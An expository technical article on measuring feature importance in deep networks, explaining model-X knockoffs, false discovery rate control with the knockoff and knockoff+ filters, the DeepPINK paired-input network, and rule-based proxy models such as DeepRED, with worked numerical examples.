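# Feature importance in deep networks from knockoff variables and rule-based proxy models

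## What it means for an input to be important

Feature importance is the study of how much each input matters, either to a model's predictions or to the quantity that the model predicts. A feature is one input variable, written X_j, and the response, written Y, is what the model predicts. In a cancer study, the features might be the activity levels of a thousand genes, and the response might be how strongly a patient's cells react to a drug. In a linear model, each feature has exactly one coefficient, so analysts can start from those. A deep neural network has no such coefficients, and researchers have developed different substitutes. Statisticians train the network on the features together with a synthetic control copy of each, called a knockoff, and keep the features that score well above their copies. Separately, machine learning researchers replace the trained network with readable if-then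 rules and determine importance from the features that appear in them.

A deep network computes its output in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation, which feeds into the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone can inspect the weights afterwards, but there are many of them and each means little on its own. For *DeepRED* (2016), Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen trained a small network to tell handwritten ones from other digits. It had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 5 units, and 2 outputs, which makes 7,900 weights, not counting the constants that units usually add. A single input pixel can affect the output through all 15 hidden units.

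### One prediction or the whole model

Many explanation methods are local, meaning that they explain a single prediction. For example, when a bank's model refuses a loan, the applicant wants to know which entries on the form counted against her. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting one prediction into a contribution from each feature. Global methods, by contrast, aim to explain the whole model or the process that generated the data, as *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes them.

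Analysts often average local contributions into a global ranking, but the local scores can be unstable. *DeepPINK* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018) cites this instability as part of its motivation, pointing to earlier work in which small random perturbations of the input dramatically changed the importance scores. A doctor who follows up the highlighted region of a scan would not want noise to move the highlight. Knockoff selection and rule extraction both give global accounts.

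### Importance in the data and importance in the model

Even for global accounts, "important" can mean two things. The first is a property of the data and involves no model. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) calls a feature X_j null if Y is independent of X_j given all the other features, meaning that X_j adds no information about Y once the others are known. A feature is important in this sense if it is not null.

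The condition "given all the other features" makes this quite different from ordinary association. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor with a panel of biomarkers, who may ask which ones are associated with the disease or whether a particular one must be measured to get the best possible prediction. Only the second question concerns nullness, and neither answer implies the other. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent coin flips and Y is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither flip alone gives any information about Y, but both are non-null because each determines Y once the other is known. Conversely, a gene that is merely correlated with a causal gene is associated with the disease but can still be null.

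The model notion concerns the trained network as a function f. The network does not depend on X_j if changing x_j alone never changes the output, whatever values the other inputs take. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses this condition under the name Dummy, an axiom that gives such a feature zero credit. Model reliance is the degree to which a trained network's output depends on a feature, whatever the feature's relation to Y. The term comes from *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018), which measures reliance through the loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. The measure is the loss after replacing the feature's value with one from another randomly drawn observation, divided by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the replacement doubles the loss.

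These notions can disagree even in a simple case. In a counterexample from Ewald and colleagues, X1 is a standard normal variable, X2 equals X1, Y is a standard normal variable independent of both, and the model is f = x1 − x2. On the original data the model always outputs 0, so its average squared error is 1. Scrambling X1 raises the error to 3. The ratio of Fisher and colleagues therefore gives the model a reliance of 3 on X1, even though X1 is unrelated to Y.

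Chen and colleagues use two experiments to argue that the right notion of importance depends on the task. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by two attribution methods and set the top ones to their average values. Predicted risk fell far more with the ranking that credits only features the model uses. For a simulated drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes, a ranking that spreads credit over correlated genes recovered more of the true 40 from a sparse linear model. However, the gene result does not quite support the data notion as defined above, because spreading credit rewards a gene for being correlated with a causal one, even if the other genes make it redundant and therefore null under that definition.

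Knockoff methods use a network to test whether a feature is important in the data. Lu and colleagues look for a set of features such that, once these are known, Y is independent of all the rest. Their method, DeepPINK, pairs each feature with its knockoff inside a network and turns the weights into scores, but the conclusion is about Y, not the network. The network can miss a feature that matters in the data. Ewald and colleagues point out that if X1 affects only the spread of Y and not its average, the model with the lowest possible squared error has zero reliance on X1, even though X1 is non-null.

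Rule extraction describes the network itself. Zilke and colleagues aim for rules that reproduce the network's behaviour in terms of its inputs. If the network uses a feature that has no bearing on the truth, a faithful set of rules should use it too.

### When one feature copies another

Duplicated features cause problems for both notions of importance. Suppose a data set records each person's height twice, as identical features X1 and X2, and Y is X1 plus random noise. Height is intuitively important, but neither feature adds information about Y once the other is known, so both are null and count as unimportant under the data notion.

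Candès and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which X3 is the difference of X1 and X2 and Y depends on their sum. Any two of the three features carry all the information, so all three are null. They treat exact redundancy as a pathology and note that standard regularity conditions rule it out. This is reasonable for theory, but in practice an analyst with duplicated columns should merge or drop them before asking which features are important, because a selection procedure that picks height in the example has made a false discovery by the definition.

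For the model notion, the difficulty is that the data cannot determine the answer. In this data set x1 always equals x2, so the functions f = x1, f = x2 and f = 5·x1 − 4·x2 give identical predictions on it. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight of a linear model in proportion to its effect on the error. Because the two columns are identical, both weights receive the same updates. Their sum moves toward 1, while their difference stays at its random starting value. Two training runs can thus produce equally good models that rely on the copies in different proportions. Fisher and colleagues treat this as one instance of the "Rashomon" effect, in which models that predict almost equally well use different information.

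Deep networks do not necessarily rely equally on redundant inputs either. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which two properties, such as colour and shape, each predicted the label perfectly. They then tried to decode each property from the trained network's activations. Colour was always substantially easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in the untrained networks. These properties are not single input variables, and information that can be decoded from the activations need not affect the output. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a network will treat redundant inputs alike.

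Attribution methods also give different results when one feature duplicates another. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) considers the function f = x1, where X2 is an exact copy of X1. A method that fills in the missing feature based on the known one gives X2 half of the credit, although the function never uses x2. A method that draws the missing feature independently of the known one gives X2 no credit.

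The paradox disappears if the copy is slightly imperfect. Here X1 is a standard normal variable, X2 is X1 plus a small independent error, and Y is X1 plus noise as before. X1 is non-null, because it carries a little information about Y that X2 lacks, and X2 is null. This holds however small the copying error is.

The importance of X1 can be hard to detect. If the copying error has a variance of 0.01, then knowing X2 leaves X1 with about 1/101 of its original variance, and we can use only this remainder to tell that Y follows X1 and not X2. A linear regression would need roughly 100 times as many observations to estimate the coefficient of X1 as precisely as it could if the features were unrelated. So a feature can be important by definition but practically undetectable at any realistic sample size. This problem matters in practice because features are normally correlated in genetics and most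 other fields where people want to select them.

### Counting the mistakes

No procedure can find the non-null features without error, so the sensible aim is to limit the errors. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of selected features that are null. If a method selects 20 features and 4 of them are null, the FDP is 4/20 = 0.2. If it selects none, the FDP is defined as 0. Analysts cannot compute the FDP on real data because they don't know which features are null.

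The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP, meaning its average over hypothetical repetitions of the whole study. A user picks a target level q, say 0.2, and wants a method that keeps the FDR at or below q. This limits only the average, so the FDP in a single study can exceed q. For example, a procedure that selects nothing in nine studies out of ten and only null features in the tenth has an FDR of 0.1, even though every feature it selects is wrong. Candès and colleagues say that people care about the FDP but cannot control it directly, and that correlation between features can make it vary widely.

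The FDR doesn't measure how many non-null features a method misses, so it should be read alongside power, the expected share of the non-null features that a method selects. If the data set behind the 20 selections holds 40 non-null features, the method has found 16 of them, a share of 0.4. Sawaya (2025), in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, notes that selecting nothing gives an FDR of zero but misses every non-null feature.

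### Why p-values were hard to get

The standard way to control the FDR uses p-values. A p-value for a feature is the probability that a null feature would produce a score at least as extreme as the one observed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure takes one p-value per feature and chooses a cutoff that controls the FDR, provided the p-values are valid and don't depend on each other in certain ways. To compute them, the analyst must know the score's distribution for null features. This distribution is known exactly for linear regression with normal noise and more observations than features. Candès and colleagues show that the usual approximations can fail badly for logistic regression, and they report that more flexible models had importance scores but no p-values.

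Lu and colleagues exaggerated slightly in 2018 when they wrote that the way to produce meaningful p-values for deep networks was "still completely unknown". *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) mentions a 2002 randomization test on network weights, and Candès and colleagues had already proposed a general method, the conditional randomization test. This test draws new values of feature X_j from its distribution given the other features, recomputes the importance score each time, and checks how unusual the original score is among the new ones. It works with any importance score, including one from a network. But it requires knowing how the features are distributed, and if each score needs a freshly trained network, 1,000 features with 1,000 draws each would require a million training runs.

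A deeper obstacle is that conditional independence is untestable without further assumptions, as Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) restates the theorem. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α for every continuous distribution in which the feature is null, then it detects a non-null feature with probability at most α under any continuous alternative, which is no better than a random guess.

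Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, considers tests whose false-alarm rate has to hold only in the limit of large samples, separately for each distribution. Any such test still has almost no power against some dependent distributions, although Sutherland constructs one that always does at least slightly better than chance. Either way, useful error control requires an assumption. Knockoff methods make assumptions about the distribution of the features and leave the relation between features and response unrestricted. Tests for network inputs have since appeared, beginning with Horel and Giesecke (2019), *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, which covers networks with a single hidden layer.

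### Rules, proxy models and fidelity

Rule extraction has its own vocabulary and no error rates of this kind. A rule is an if-then statement, such as "if x1 is greater than 0.4 and x3 is at most 0.2, then class A". Each condition in the if-part is a term, so this rule has two. Zilke and colleagues use the total number of terms in a set of rules as a rough measure of how hard the set is to understand. Their algorithm, DeepRED, extracts such rules layer by layer.

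The finished rules serve as a proxy model, a simpler model built to imitate a network. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the proxy gives the same prediction as the network. It differs from accuracy, which compares predictions with the truth. Suppose a network sorts 1,000 cases into two classes and gets 970 right, and a proxy agrees with the network on 950. The proxy's fidelity is 95%, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 92% to 98%. It is 92% if the network was right on all 50 cases where they disagree, and 98% if those 50 include all 30 of the network's mistakes.

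Rules can have high fidelity to a network without mentioning the features it uses. For example, if X2 is an exact copy of X1, rules about x2 alone can agree on every input in the data with a network that depends only on x1.

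## How knockoff variables control false discoveries

The knockoff method fits one model to the features and their synthetic copies, then compares the two importance scores in each pair. A null feature should score higher than its copy about half the time. So the number of features that score far below their copies is an estimate of how many null features score far above theirs by chance. The analyst then chooses a cutoff that keeps this estimate small relative to the number of features selected.

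### What the analyst has to assume

*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced the method for linear regression. The response is assumed to be a weighted sum of the features plus normally distributed noise, and a feature is null when its weight is zero. The feature values are fixed, so only the noise is random. The analyst doesn't need to know how large the noise is or how many features matter, but does need more observations than features.

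Their knockoffs are columns of numbers that reproduce the correlations in the table. The importance scores may use the data only through the products of columns with each other and with the response. This works for linear regression but generally rules out neural networks, because a network passes each row through nonlinear functions and its weights depend on more than these products. The noise assumption also matters. When Barber and Candès simulated heavy-tailed noise on a real table of HIV mutations, which they consider a very hard case for the method, the FDR reached 25.72% against a target of 20%, although a stricter version stayed at 20.31%.

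The "model-X" approach of Candès and colleagues puts the assumptions on the features instead. It assumes that each observation is drawn independently from the same population and that the analyst knows the joint distribution of the features. There can be more features than observations, and the response can depend on the features in any way. The analyst therefore doesn't have to specify the relation that the network is supposed to learn, which makes knockoffs usable with deep networks.

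The exact guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the joint distribution of the features, which is difficult when there are a thousand of them. Candès and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable when experimenters set the features themselves, as in gene knockout experiments, or when they have many extra observations without responses. In most other applications, the analyst has to estimate the distribution, and the exact guarantee no longer applies.

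### The two conditions for a valid knockoff

Model-X knockoffs are new variables, one for each feature, that satisfy two conditions. We write X̃_j for the knockoff of X_j.

1. Exchanging any features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. This is swap exchangeability. With three features, for example, the list (X1, X̃2, X̃3, X̃1, X2, X3) must have the same distribution as (X1, X2, X3, X̃1, X̃2, X̃3).
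2. Once the features are known, the knockoffs are independent of Y. This holds automatically if the analyst makes the knockoffs without looking at Y.

Swap exchangeability has to hold for every set of exchanges, which is a much stronger requirement than giving each knockoff the right average and spread. It implies that X̃1 has the same correlation with both X2 and X̃2 as X1 has with X2. The correlation between X1 and its own knockoff is only partly constrained. Useful knockoffs differ from their originals as much as the conditions allow, because exact copies would satisfy both conditions but make every comparison a tie. If the features are independent of each other, a fresh independent draw of each one is enough, but correlated features need more elaborate constructions.

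Duplicated columns show how the conditions limit the method. In the earlier example of height recorded twice, X1 always equals X2 and both features are null. Swapping X1 with its knockoff must not change the joint distribution, so X̃1 must also always equal X2, and therefore X1. No score can then separate the feature from its knockoff, so the method correctly selects neither column. If X2 is only a near-copy of X1, then X̃1 must be close to X1, and the method will struggle to detect X1 even if it is non-null.

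### Why a shuffled column is not a knockoff

Shuffling the rows of each column would be a much simpler way to create controls with no link to the response, and it requires no knowledge of the features' distribution. However, the shuffled copies lose their correlations with the original features. Applying the same shuffle to all columns preserves only the copies' correlations with each other.

Barber and Candès demonstrated the problem with 300 simulated observations of 100 features, where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.3. The response was 3.5 times the sum of the first 30 features, plus noise, so the other 70 features were null. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. At a high penalty, all coefficients are zero, and features enter the model one by one as the penalty falls.

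Many null features entered the model at moderate penalties because they were correlated with the 30 relevant features. The shuffled copies had no such correlation and entered only when the penalty was extremely small. The null features therefore tended to look more important than their controls, and the comparison counted them as discoveries. A knockoff of a null feature has the same correlations with the relevant features as the null feature itself, so it enters the model equally early on average. Over 1,000 trials with a target FDR of 20%, shuffled controls gave an FDR of 45.61%, while knockoffs gave 12.29%.

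### A score that changes sign

After fitting a model to the features and knockoffs together, the analyst has an importance score Z_j for each feature and Z̃_j for its knockoff. The knockoff statistic W_j combines the two, most simply as

W_j = Z_j − Z̃_j.

A large positive W_j is evidence that X_j is non-null. Candès and colleagues mostly use the size of the Lasso coefficient as the importance score. Barber and Candès instead record the penalties at which X_j and its knockoff enter the Lasso. They set W_j to the larger of the two penalties, with a plus sign if X_j entered first and a minus sign if its knockoff did.

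The statistic must have the flip-sign property, meaning that exchanging X_j with its knockoff in the data changes the sign of W_j and leaves every other W_k unchanged. The difference above has this property if the fitting procedure treats all columns alike, so that exchanging two columns only exchanges their scores. A procedure that penalised knockoffs more heavily than features would violate the property.

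The analyst can choose from many scores that meet this constraint. For example, Candès and colleagues suggest fitting both a Lasso and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and taking the scores from whichever predicts better on held-out data. The analyst can also build prior beliefs about the features into the score. If those beliefs are wrong, the method may find fewer relevant features, but the limit on false discoveries still holds.

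### Why the signs of null scores are coin flips

The error guarantee comes from a symmetry that null features have and non-null features generally lack. Take a single null feature X_j. The joint probability of the features, knockoffs and response is the product of two factors:

p(x, x̃) · p(y | x, x̃).

The second factor, p(y | x, x̃), equals p(y | x) because the knockoffs carry no further information about Y once the features are known. Since X_j is null, we can also drop x_j, which leaves only the other features. Exchanging x_j and x̃_j does not change the first factor, p(x, x̃), by swap exchangeability, and it does not change the second because that factor contains neither variable. The joint distribution of the features, knockoffs and response therefore stays the same. Repeating the argument one feature at a time extends it to any set of null features. The argument fails for a non-null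 feature because y depends on x_j given the other features, so x_j stays in the second factor.

By the flip-sign property, exchanging a null feature with its knockoff turns W_j into −W_j. The exchange does not change the distribution of the data, so the distribution of the scores also stays the same. Therefore, given the magnitudes of all the scores, the signs of the null scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. For example, if three null features have scores of magnitude 2, 1 and 0.5, each of the eight possible sign patterns has probability 1/8.

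The main obstacle to computing p-values for deep networks is that nobody knows how large a null feature's score tends to be. Knockoffs avoid this problem because only the signs need to be predictable, and the magnitudes can have any distribution. Barber and Candès call the signs "one-bit p-values".

### The two cutoffs

Suppose the analyst selects every feature whose score W_j is at least some cutoff t. An unknown number of these are null. By the coin-flip property, this number has the same distribution as the number of null features with scores of −t or less, which is at most the total number of features with scores of −t or less. The analyst can count that total.

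Let S(t) be the number of features with W_j ≥ t and N(t) the number with W_j ≤ −t. The ratio N(t)/S(t) then estimates the false discovery proportion, and it tends to err on the high side because some of the negative scores may belong to non-null features. Barber and Candès give two rules for choosing the cutoff at a target level q:

- Knockoff filter: use the smallest t for which N(t) / S(t) ≤ q.
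- Knockoff+ filter: use the smallest t for which (1 + N(t)) / S(t) ≤ q.

The candidates for t are the nonzero magnitudes of the scores. If S(t) is zero, the rules divide by 1 instead. If no candidate satisfies the inequality, the filter selects nothing.

As an example, take q = 0.2 and twelve features with scores 9, 8, 7, 6.5, 6, 5, −4, 3.5, 3, −2, 1 and −0.5. The lowest cutoff, 0.5, would select all nine features with positive scores, but three features have negative scores, so the estimated FDP is 3/9. Raising the cutoff gives the following:

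| Cutoff t | S(t) | N(t) | N(t) / S(t) | (1 + N(t)) / S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 3.5 | 7 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |

The plain knockoff filter stops at t = 3, where its ratio first falls to 0.2 or below, and selects eight features. The knockoff+ filter stops at t = 5 and selects six, leaving out the features with scores of 3.5 and 3. The score of −4 is larger in magnitude than either, so it is still counted at those thresholds, and the extra 1 in the knockoff+ numerator raises the numerator from 1 to 2, which keeps the ratio above 0.2.

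### Why the cutoff can depend on the data

The coin-flip argument shows that the estimate is sensible at a fixed cutoff. But the filter uses the scores to pick a cutoff where the estimate is low, and it might be low there by luck. Barber and Candès rule this out with a stopping-time argument.

Let V⁺(t) be the number of null features with W_j ≥ t and V⁻(t) the number with W_j ≤ −t. At the knockoff+ cutoff,

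FDP = V⁺/S = (1 + N)/S · V⁺/(1 + N) ≤ q · V⁺/(1 + V⁻).

The inequality holds because the cutoff rule makes (1 + N)/S at most q, and because N is at least V⁻. The remaining step is to show that V⁺/(1 + V⁻) is at most 1 on average.

If we count all the null features with nonzero scores, the ratio is the number of heads divided by one plus the number of tails. For m fair coin flips, its average is exactly 1 − 1/2^m, which is less than 1. With two flips, for example, the ratio is 0, 1/2 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its average is 0.75. Without the extra 1 in the denominator, two heads would mean dividing by zero.

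As the cutoff rises step by step, the features with the smallest magnitudes drop out first. If three positive and two negative null scores remain, the ratio is 3/(1 + 2) = 1. The next null score to drop out is equally likely to have any of the five signs. With probability 3/5 it is positive and the ratio falls to 2/3. With probability 2/5 it is negative and the ratio rises to 3/2. The average after the step is still 3/5 · 2/3 + 2/5 · 3/2 = 1. In general, the expected ratio after a step is never higher than the current ratio, which makes the ratio a supermartingale.

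The knockoff+ filter stops at the first cutoff where its inequality holds. Checking the inequality requires only the counts at that cutoff, not the order of the signs still to come, so the cutoff is a stopping time. By the optional stopping theorem, stopping at such a time cannot raise the average of a supermartingale above its starting value. The ratio therefore averages at most 1 at the chosen cutoff, so the FDR is at most q for any sample size and any number of features.

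### What the plain filter guarantees

The plain filter's rule ensures only that N is at most q·S, without the extra 1. The same argument then gives a bound on a modified FDR:

E[ V⁺ / (S + 1/q) ] ≤ q,

where E is the average over repetitions. With q = 0.2, this adds 5 to the number of selected features before computing the false share. That hardly matters for a selection of 100 features, where 20 false ones give a share of 0.19 instead of 0.20. But if a filter selects a single feature and it is null, the modified share is only 1/6 while the real one is 1.

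The plain filter can badly exceed its target FDR when no feature is relevant. The score with the largest magnitude is then positive with probability 1/2. When it is positive, the filter's ratio at that cutoff is 0/1, which satisfies any target, so the filter selects at least one feature. Every selected feature is a false discovery, so the FDR is at least 50% whatever the value of q.

The gap is small when many features are relevant. Barber and Candès simulated 3,000 observations of 1,000 uncorrelated features, 30 of them relevant, with a target FDR of 20%. The plain filter had an FDR of 18.72% and found 67.50% of the relevant features, while knockoff+ had an FDR of 15.05% and found 61.54%. When they raised the correlation between neighbouring features to 0.9, both filters typically selected fewer than five features, and the plain filter's FDR rose to 26.67%.

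Candès and colleagues used the plain filter in all their simulations. They report that its false discovery rate exceeded the target only when power was extremely low, and then only slightly. But an analyst usually doesn't know in advance whether power will be low, so knockoff+ is the safer default.

### The smallest possible selection

A drawback of the extra 1 is that the filter must select at least 1/q features or none at all. Since 1 + N(t) is always at least 1, the knockoff+ inequality can hold only if S(t) is at least 1/q. This minimum is 5 features at q = 0.2, 10 at q = 0.1 and 20 at q = 0.05.

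This is no obstacle in a study with 40 relevant genes, but it is a serious one when only a few features are relevant. Suppose exactly three features are relevant and their effects are so strong that their scores are always positive and larger than all the others. At q = 0.2, knockoff+ can select them only if it also selects at least two null features. The two null scores largest in magnitude are both positive a quarter of the time, and other ways of meeting the inequality are rare. So the filter finds the three features in only about 26% of repetitions and nearly always selects nothing in the rest. More data would not help, because the limit comes from the random signs of the null scores.

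When it does select features here, at least 40% of them are false. The FDR stays below 20% only because the many empty selections count as error-free. An analyst who expects few relevant features can accept a higher q, which lowers the minimum number of features selected, or use the plain filter with its weaker guarantee. Barber and Candès also suggest making several knockoffs per feature, so that each comparison yields more than a single sign.

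### What the guarantee covers

The FDR is an average over repetitions of the study, and what changes between repetitions depends on the setting. In Barber and Candès's setting, each repetition adds new noise to the same table of features. In the model-X setting, each repetition draws new observations and new knockoffs. Candès and colleagues show that the bound also holds if we keep the observed responses fixed and average only over the features and knockoffs. In each case, the false discovery proportion of a single selection can be well above q, as in the example with three relevant features.

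The random draw of the knockoffs alone can change the result a lot. Candès and colleagues applied the plain filter to genetic data from 4,913 people with and without Crohn's disease. Neighbouring genetic variants are highly correlated, so they grouped 377,749 variants into 71,145 clusters and tested one representative of each, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. They ran the filter ten times on the same data, drawing new knockoffs each time. The runs selected 18 clusters on average and 38 different clusters in total. Five clusters appeared in every run, and 11 appeared in only one.

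These numbers are consistent with the guarantee, which doesn't limit how much selections may vary. Ramdas (2026) argues in *The stable false discovery rate* that a list with a controlled FDR gives little indication of how easily its findings could change. He also points out that a randomized method's guarantee can hold on average over its random draws without holding for every fixed draw. An analyst therefore can't redraw the knockoffs until the list looks right and still claim the original error rate. Short lists deserve particular caution because one false discovery makes up a larger share of them. Candès and colleagues mention that knockoffs can also control the probability of making k or more false selections, for a chosen k.

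The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the method will find anything. A score that ignored the response could still have the flip-sign property. Each of its signs would be positive or negative with equal probability, for relevant and null features alike, and knockoff+ would keep the FDR below q by selecting nothing most of the time. Power depends on how well the score separates relevant features from their knockoffs and how different the knockoffs are from the originals.

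In practice the power can be good. In the simulation with 30 relevant features, knockoff+ found 61.54% of them, compared with 48.88% for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. But Candès and colleagues found that their conditional randomization test had higher power than knockoffs in a simulation with 400 observations and 600 features. That test took about three years of computing time on a single processor, while the knockoff method took about six hours because it needs only one fit per data set. When Lu and colleagues fed features and knockoffs directly into an ordinary neural network, the power was extremely low in most of their simulations and sometimes zero.

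## DeepPINK: pairing each input with its knockoff inside the network

Lu and colleagues designed DeepPINK ("Deep feature selection using Paired-Input Nonlinear Knockoffs") to overcome the low power of an ordinary network that takes p features and their p knockoffs as inputs. In simulations where the response was half the cube of a weighted sum of ten features, plus noise, the ordinary network found 89% of the relevant features when p was 50, 26% when p was 100, and none when p was 200 or 400. It did better with a linear response, but its power still fell from 1 to about 0.4 as p grew.

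DeepPINK puts one small layer in front of the ordinary network. In the same simulations, it found at least 95% of the relevant features at every value of p.

### The paired layer

In an ordinary network, a feature and its knockoff each have their own weight to every unit of the first hidden layer, and these weights start at different random values. Their importance scores can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the data, and this noise can hide a real difference between the feature and its knockoff.

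The extra layer in DeepPINK has p units, which Lu and colleagues call filters. Filter j receives only X_j and its knockoff, and it outputs

F_j = z_j·x_j + z̃_j·x̃_j

without any nonlinear function. The two filter weights, z_j and z̃_j, start at the same value. The rest of the network receives only the sum F_j, so it has no way to treat the feature and the knockoff differently.

The filters feed a network with two hidden layers, each with p rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, the whole network has about two million weights. An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, pushes unhelpful weights toward zero. Its strength is of the order of √(2 log p / n) for n observations, which is about 0.12 when p and n are both 1,000. Training minimises the squared error with Adam, a form of gradient descent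 that adapts the step size for each weight. The initial learning rate is 0.001, with 10 observations per step.

In plain gradient descent on a single observation, one step changes z_j by −η·g·x_j and z̃_j by −η·g·x̃_j, where η is the learning rate and g is the derivative of the error with respect to the filter's output. Both weights have the same g because they share the filter, so the gap between them changes by −η·g·(x_j − x̃_j). Since the gap starts at zero, only differences between the two columns can make the weights differ. DeepPINK uses Adam, which rescales the steps, so the formula is not exact there, but the two weights still start equal.

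Lu and colleagues describe this as a competition between each feature and its knockoff, and they credit it for the gain in power. That is plausible, but their simulations compare the complete design with other methods, so they don't separate the effect of the equal starting weights from that of the shared filter. An ordinary network could also start each knockoff column with the same weights as its feature.

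A reviewer of the paper by Lu and colleagues asked whether the method selects features for the original network or for the modified one. Strictly, it does neither, because the knockoff guarantee is about Y, not either network. An analyst who already has a trained network can't use DeepPINK to explain it. She has to train a new network, whose predictions may depend partly on synthetic columns, and, as *SelectPFN* (2026) points out, she has to do so again for every data set. The same reviewer rightly saw a disconnect between presenting DeepPINK as a way to interpret networks and using a network to measure importance in the data.

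### From weights to a score

The score combines the filter weights, which compare a feature with its own knockoff, and the later weights, which measure how much the output depends on that filter.

Let W⁽⁰⁾ be the list of p weights that lead out of the filters, one for each. W⁽¹⁾ holds the weights into the first hidden layer, W⁽²⁾ those between the hidden layers, and W⁽³⁾ those from the second hidden layer to the output. The superscripts distinguish these from the knockoff statistic W_j. The weight of filter j in the rest of the network is then

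w_j = W⁽⁰⁾_j · (W⁽¹⁾W⁽²⁾W⁽³⁾)_j.

The matrix product adds up paths. A path from filter j to the output passes through one unit in each hidden layer, and its contribution is the product of the weights along the way. There are p² such paths for each filter. Multiplying by the filter weights gives the two importance scores, and the statistic is the difference of their squares:

Z_j = z_j·w_j and Z̃_j = z̃_j·w_j

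W_j = Z_j² − Z̃_j² = w_j²·(z_j² − z̃_j²).

Since w_j² is never negative, the sign of W_j depends only on which filter weight is larger in magnitude. The later layers can shrink or enlarge the score but can't change its sign.

Take a network with two features. Suppose that after training the filter weights are z_1 = 0.9 and z̃_1 = 0.1 for the first pair, and z_2 = 0.4 and z̃_2 = 0.5 for the second. The other weights are:

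- W⁽⁰⁾ = (1, 0.5)
- W⁽¹⁾ has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.2, −0.4), one row for each filter
- W⁽²⁾ has rows (0.5, 1) and (0.8, 0.4)
- W⁽³⁾ = (1, 0.5)

Starting from the output, W⁽²⁾W⁽³⁾ is (1, 1), because 0.5·1 + 1·0.5 = 1 and 0.8·1 + 0.4·0.5 = 1. Multiplying by W⁽¹⁾ gives (1.5, −0.2), and multiplying entry by entry by W⁽⁰⁾ gives w = (1.5, −0.1). The statistics are

W_1 = 1.5²·(0.9² − 0.1²) = 2.25·0.8 = 1.8

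W_2 = (−0.1)²·(0.4² − 0.5²) = 0.01·(−0.09) = −0.0009.

The first feature clearly outweighs its knockoff and matters to the output. The second is slightly outweighed by its knockoff, and the output hardly depends on either, so the second feature's score is close to zero.

If the hidden units were linear, Z_j would be exactly the network's coefficient on x_j. This is no longer true with ReLUs, because a unit that outputs 0 blocks every path through it, but the score still counts those paths. The reviewer also asked for some theoretical analysis of this choice of score, which the paper does not provide.

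### Does the score flip its sign?

Lu and colleagues rely on the general theory of knockoffs for false discovery control. The theory applies to DeepPINK if its scores have the flip-sign property.

Suppose the analyst swaps the columns of X_1 and X̃_1 in the example above and trains again with the same random seed. The two filter weights start out equal, so the swap does not change the network's initial output. In the first step, z_1 receives the update that z̃_1 received in the original run, and vice versa. The output and the weights in the later layers then still match the original run. This pattern repeats at every step. Training ends with z_1 = 0.1 and z̃_1 = 0.9, so W_1 is −1.8 and W_2 is still −0.0009.

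The argument requires the training procedure to treat each input and its knockoff alike, but it doesn't require training to find the best possible weights or even to finish.

The equal starting weights are the easiest part of the method to get wrong. To save time, an analyst might add the knockoff columns, with small weights, to a network she has already trained on the original features. Every feature, including the null ones, would then start with an advantage over its knockoff, and the null features' scores would tend to be positive.

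The penalty and the optimiser must also be symmetric. DeepPINK's L1 penalty is symmetric because it depends only on the magnitudes of the weights, not on which columns they belong to. Adam keeps separate running averages for each weight but updates them all by the same rule, so exchanging two columns also exchanges their averages. Zou and Tian (2026), in *GRIP2*, prove the flip-sign property for a related network from the symmetry of its loss and penalty. For a deep network, such symmetry ensures only that every solution has a mirror image. Which of the two training reaches depends on the starting weights and the random choices made during training.

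Those random choices include the starting weights of the later layers and the order of the observations, and neither depends on the order of the columns. Candès and colleagues also allow the analyst to set a penalty from the data, for example by cross-validation, as long as reordering the columns would not change the result. Choosing the training run with the smallest prediction error on held-out data therefore preserves the symmetry, but choosing the run that selects the most features breaks it, because this favours runs in which the original features happened to score higher than their knockoffs. Lu and colleagues trained each network five times with different seeds in every repetition, and averaging each feature's five scores would preserve the symmetry.

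### Random starting weights are also valid

An ordinary network with random starting weights fails the exact version of this test. With a given seed, X_1 might start with larger weights than its knockoff. Swapping the two columns doesn't move the weights, so the knockoff then starts with the larger ones, and the second run may not mirror the first.

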